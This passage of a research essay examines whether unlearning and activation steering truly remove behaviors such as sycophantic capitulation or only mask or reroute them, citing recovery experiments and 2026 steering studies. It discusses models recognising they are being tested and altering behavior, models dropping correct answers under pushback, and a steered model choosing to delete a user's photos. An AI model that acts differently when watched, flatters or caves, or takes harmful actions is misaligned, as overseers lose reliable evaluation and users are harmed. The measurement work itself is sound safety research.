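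recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The recovery rate for facts learned in the original training was at least 88 percent for every tested method that left other knowledge mostly intact. These methods had therefore hidden most of the information without removing it.

They also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge where they knew it existed. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. This left the first half unchanged, so the birthdays were still stored there. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent.

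For birthdays taught and unlearned in the ordinary way, two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35 percent. The questions had four options, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35 percent is close to what guessing would produce. Information learned in a brief extra round of training may be easier to remove than information learned in the original training, so tests on invented facts can make a method look better than it is.

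Deeb and Roger rejected the simpler measure of counting the training steps a model needs to relearn something, because nobody knew how many steps would count as fast. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provided a baseline in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models gave almost the same probabilities.

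When both models were trained on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. It had retained something the English-only model never had, even though the two had behaved alike. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Models trained on arithmetic showed similar results for multiplication and division. Testing outputs alone could not have revealed this difference, so it is the clearest case for including relearning in the table.

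Lee and colleagues also used the finding to make unlearning more thorough. They applied ordinary unlearning methods to models, then trained new networks to imitate the results. The new networks relearned the material far more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

### Newer results on unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it damages other knowledge. When other knowledge stays intact, reversible forgetting resembles masking and irreversible forgetting resembles removal. If other knowledge collapses too, the result is disruption, which can also be reversible. The scheme has no category for rerouting. They found removal very hard to achieve. For example, after a single round of unlearning with either of two methods, relearning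 brought the model's accuracy on the forgotten material back to about 77 percent, compared with 78.9 percent originally.

That test used the forgotten material itself as the relearning data, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. Xu and colleagues found that training on other data also restored the knowledge, but more slowly, which suggests that new learning doesn't explain all of the recovery.

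*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that relearning data brings back forgotten material more effectively when its sentence structure is similar than when its topic is. Data on an unrelated topic may therefore still prompt recovery through its wording. Giving the comparison model exactly the same data controls for this effect.

A model that has unlearned something can also relearn it more slowly than a model that never learned it. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it. After 50 training updates on the forgotten category, the unlearned generators of handwritten digits produced less of it than the retrained one, while the unlearned generators of faces produced more. The digit generators may have acquired some resistance to the category, which a model that had never seen it would lack.

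Excess suppression also shows up in outputs. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far unlearned models' output probabilities were from those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. On a benchmark of facts about invented authors, methods that lower the probability of the forgotten answers had distances of 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the earlier probabilities. A heavily suppressed model gives the right answer less often than a model never trained on those facts would by guessing.

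*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) found that even suppressing the right amount is hard. It tested three settings chosen because they removed about as much as retraining would on one set of data. On new data they removed 1.93, 1.61 and 1.18 times as much, and the two strongest moved the model away from the retrained one. A very low rate of flattery doesn't prove removal either, because an honest model would still praise a good poem.

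### From changed weights to steering

These results apply only partly to steering. Unlearning is meant to remove information from the weights, whereas steering leaves all of it there. If a researcher trains a model with steering on, the model will probably relearn the suppressed behavior quickly, since most of the mechanism is intact and training only has to compensate for one edit. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence about whether any route to the behavior was working before training began. Slow relearning would be more surprising and more informative.

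The comparison model is also harder to obtain. Lee and colleagues could leave Korean out of the training data, but flattery appears throughout ordinary text, and nobody can filter it out as cleanly. Training two small models, one with labeled examples of flattery and one without, would be a feasible substitute, though conclusions from them might not hold for larger models.

Unlearning adjusts many weights at once and can build a new mask in the process, which researchers then have to find. Steering avoids this complication because a steering edit is a known formula at a known place. The lesson from unlearning that best applies to steering is the need for a reference. A researcher has to know what a model without the behavior would do before deciding whether a steered model matches it.

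### The capitulation direction

Three studies from 2026 show how far the table can help interpret a real steering result. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer and drops it when the user objects. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions and pushed back in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert, each with five wordings. A "flip" means that the model was right at first and then committed to a wrong answer.

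Each model's direction was the average difference between its flips and firm answers on questions that had produced both. Before its effects were tested, the direction had to separate flips from firm answers on a question left out of the calculation, with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and do so better than directions computed from shuffled labels. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen firm answer, so 0.5 is chance. Only the three largest models passed: Qwen2.5-7B at 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B at 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.710.

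They then deleted the direction at every layer and tested new questions:

| Model | Gate | Flips before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passed at 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passed at 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Failed at 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

The smallest model served as the negative control. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that if deletion merely disturbed models generally, deleting a direction that had failed the gate from this model should also have changed its behavior. The control is too weak to support this argument. Its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, and the comparison is between different models. They would need to delete matched random directions from Qwen2.5-7B to show that the direction itself mattered.

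They also conclude that how far a direction clears the gate predicts whether deleting it will change behavior. This conclusion rests on three models from two families. They had not yet tested deletion on Qwen2.5-14B, where they expect it to have no effect.

Nearly three-quarters of the flips in Qwen2.5-7B survived the deletion, so this was at most partial removal. The rate at which the model withdrew its answers instead of changing them went from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, which rules out one kind of rerouting. Disruption is harder to rule out, because the comparison covers only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the deletion. It therefore can't show whether the model became less accurate or more stubborn in general. Before the deletion, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 19.4 percent of its wrong answers after pushback, and a deletion that also lowered this figure would be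 much less attractive.

### Five hazards of measurement

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five problems that changed or could have changed their conclusions. Two concern what counts as the behavior. The first is that a model that stops defending a right answer can either switch to a wrong one (a flip) or commit to none (a withdrawal). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the odds of a flip were 0.41 times as high under emotional pushback as under simple doubt, but the odds of a flip or a withdrawal were 1.47 times as high. The second is the wording of the pushback. Some versions did not ask the model to reconsider, and models replied to the framing, for example by saying that they have no friends whose opinion could matter. Such replies made up between 50 and 99 percent of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model. A researcher could mistake the effects of either problem for rerouting.

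Running the same model at lower numerical precision changed about one verdict in ten, which could easily produce or hide a 4.8-point effect if the changes didn't cancel out. The software used to edit activations also made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself endlessly in 13 percent of its answers, compared with less than 1 percent in the ordinary program. This happened equally often with and without the deletion, so it didn't bias the comparison. If only the edited model had run in that software, the repetition could have been mistaken for disruption caused by the deletion.

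The last problem was a flawed statistical threshold, which can make a signal look absent when it is present. Each attention head's threshold was the average of its shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. Some heads' shuffled scores varied so widely that this threshold was too high to reach. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, above the 0.821 needed to beat the best of all heads in shuffled data, but below its own threshold of 0.924.

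They report another weakness, which affects the direction itself. Each question appeared only once with each kind of pushback, so when they compared a flip with a firm answer on the same question, the two always involved different kinds of pushback. The direction may therefore partly reflect how the user objected. Directions computed separately for each kind of pushback were broadly similar, which suggests that the kind of pushback does not fully explain the direction.

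### The derailing direction

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a larger effect with a better control. He gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 100 requests, such as comforting a friend whose father had just died, and a panel of models labeled the replies. The panel labeled 42 of them "derailed", or off-task, which for this model mostly meant asking a clarifying question instead of answering.

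He computed a direction from half of the requests and deleted it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves:

| Derailed replies out of 50 | No deletion | Direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first split, 14 replies stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The two halves of the data produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

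Deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so it had some effect on the model. It is still a weak control, because it removes very little activity, and a reply's wording can change after a much smaller disturbance than the one caused by deleting the chosen direction.

The derailing rate rose steadily, from 0 to 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and finally 86 percent, as he moved from subtracting the direction at strength 12 to adding it at strength 12. The replies stayed fluent at both extremes, which is evidence against disruption. Subtraction at full strength stopped derailing entirely, while deletion left a rate of 10 to 18 percent. A strength of 12 was about the length of the whole residual stream at that layer, so subtraction probably pushed the model well past neutral, toward answering even when asking a question would have been sensible.

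The counts don't show what replaced the derailments in the 14 and 18 changed replies. A reply that answers first and asks for details at the end might no longer count as derailed, even though the model is still asking. That would be rerouting into a variant that the label misses. Reading the changed replies would show whether this happened.

The direction may also act earlier than the decision to ask. A classifier could predict derailing from the large model's activations with 87 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of reply). The same kind of classifier reached 72 percent using activations from a much smaller Llama model that had never produced these replies. Much of the signal was therefore in the requests, presumably in how ambiguous they were. Deleting the direction may make the model treat a vague request as clear. That would change the behavior just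 as much, but the researcher would have found an input to the decision rather than the decision itself. Testing the deletion on other tasks that depend on noticing ambiguity could show which of these the direction represents.

### An ablation that started from the floor

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a direction in the activations of 25 models that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger and other topics. They edited the weights so that no layer could write along this direction, then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or tried to mislead them. In 24 models, the replies were essentially the same as before the edit.

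This result can't show whether the direction does anything in normal use, because the models had shown no distress for the edit to reduce. Before the edit, they mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues make this point and contrast their experiment with lesion studies, in which the subject shows the behavior beforehand. Similarly, damaging a brain area in someone who was already silent wouldn't show a neurologist whether that area supports speech.

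This is a floor effect, and more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help. The researcher needs prompts that often produce the behavior in the unedited model, perhaps in half of its replies. A more sensitive measure, such as the probability of a distressed reply, can also help because it may change even if the model never writes one.

The one exception shows why researchers should look at more than the target behavior. After the edit, Gemma 2 2B sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke, for example by replying to an insult that it was glad the user was enjoying the humor. Counting only distressed replies would have missed this, because that count stayed at zero throughout. The error occurred in up to 26 of 100 replies, but never in the unedited model or after the removal of a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction or a random one.

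A null result is also informative only if the edit worked. Editing the weights along a single direction reduced activity along that direction to zero at every layer. Some of the other methods tested, which changed activations during the run, reduced it by only about 40 percent. Null results from those methods could simply mean that the direction was still active.

The same study also steered models by adding the direction, and the results show how much the other tests can depend on the model and the steering strength. When steered, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B chose a button that deletes the user's photos over one that does nothing in 75 percent of trials, compared with 13 percent with random directions and none without steering. Its accuracy on factual questions didn't change. But steering lowered the 72B version's accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100 to 76.5 percent,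 so the effect on its choices is harder to separate from general disruption.

Even for the 32B version, the choices may not mean what they seem to. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts. At half the steering strength, most choices hardly changed. At one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button was listed first. A study that used one strength and one question would have missed these problems.

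### Awareness of being tested

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which can change their behavior. Tagliabue and colleagues expect that the most capable models would notice the artificial setup of their button task. They suggest that the models they steered either were unaware of it or lost that awareness because of the steering. Their results can't distinguish these possibilities, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its output.

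Researchers who steer a model against awareness of testing also have to distinguish removal from masking. Suppose a model says in 40 percent of its answers that it may be in a test, and subtracting a direction lowers this to 2 percent. Counting mentions can't show whether the steering stopped the model from noticing the test or only from saying so.

A better test uses pairs of prompts that pose the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. Suppose the unsteered model follows a rule in 95 percent of the obvious tests and 80 percent of the disguised ones. If the 15-point gap remains after steering, the model still responds to the signs, and steering has reduced only the mentions. If the gap closes, awareness may have stopped affecting the behavior, or the steering may have acted on rule-following directly. The researcher should therefore check that steering with matched random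 directions does not close the gap and that the steered model can still identify a test when asked.

### Can anyone show that a behavior is absent?

Any claim that a behavior has been removed is open to the objection that some untried prompt might bring it back, however many tests the model has passed. Deeb and Roger concede a similar limit in their own method. Retraining a model on some facts might not bring back the others if each fact was hidden in a different part of the network. Failing to recover a fact therefore doesn't prove that it is gone, although recovering it does prove that the information was there.

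The objection is correct about absence without limits, but researchers rarely need that. They can state how often the behavior might still occur and where the statement applies. If a behavior appears in none of n independent prompts, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of the answers to 300 prompts contain flattery, the rate of flattery is probably below 1 percent. This estimate applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, at the same steering strength and with answers of similar length. A claim about deliberately misleading prompts or long conversations requires a separate sample.

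The limit also assumes that the test would have detected the behavior if it had occurred. A positive control checks this, and it should be about as hard to detect as what the researcher is looking for. Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays in its early layers is a good example, because the knowledge was hidden but known to be there. Aamir and Bin Adil used an easier control, pushback in conversations, which is plainly visible in the text. Their method perfectly separated conversations with pushback from those without it in all eight models, and they take this as evidence that the failures in small models reflect a real absence of the capitulation direction. But a method that detects pushback might still miss a faint or complicated signal.

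To support a claim of removal, researchers might report that after they deleted a direction at every layer, the model showed no flattery on 300 new prompts about poems and opinions, in answers of up to 500 words. They would also report that accuracy on other tasks fell by less than 1 point, and that the same test detected flattery in a model where they had hidden it. Later work could still challenge the claim by finding flattery within the stated range or by showing that the range was too narrow to be useful.

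### When a lower rate is enough

Removal is often unnecessary. Deeb and Roger make this point about dangerous knowledge, where making the information hard to reach may be enough. The standard can be even lower for everyday sycophancy. If a company wants its assistant to give in less often when users wrongly object, a drop from 17.8 to 13.0 percent is useful even if nobody knows how it happened. The improvement only has to hold up in ordinary use, without reducing accuracy or making the model reject valid corrections.

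Rerouting matters when the new form of the behavior is worse or harder to notice than the old one. An assistant that stops praising bad poems and starts leaving out their faults has become less useful, because users can discount obvious flattery but can't see what was left out. A rerouted behavior may also respond to different conditions, so that it is rare in short tests and common in long conversations. Rerouting doesn't matter to the user if the model reaches the same harmless result by another path.

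Masking matters when someone may later change the model. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance that unlearning had suppressed, so a mask in the weights may not survive a routine update. An update can also undermine a steering edit, by shifting the model's directions until the old vector no longer matches the behavior. The company would need to repeat its tests after every update.

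A lower rate of a behavior is never enough to support a claim about how the model works. A researcher who says that a direction carries sycophancy has to rule out masking, rerouting and disruption, even if the assistant has become pleasant to use, because in each of those cases the direction does something else.
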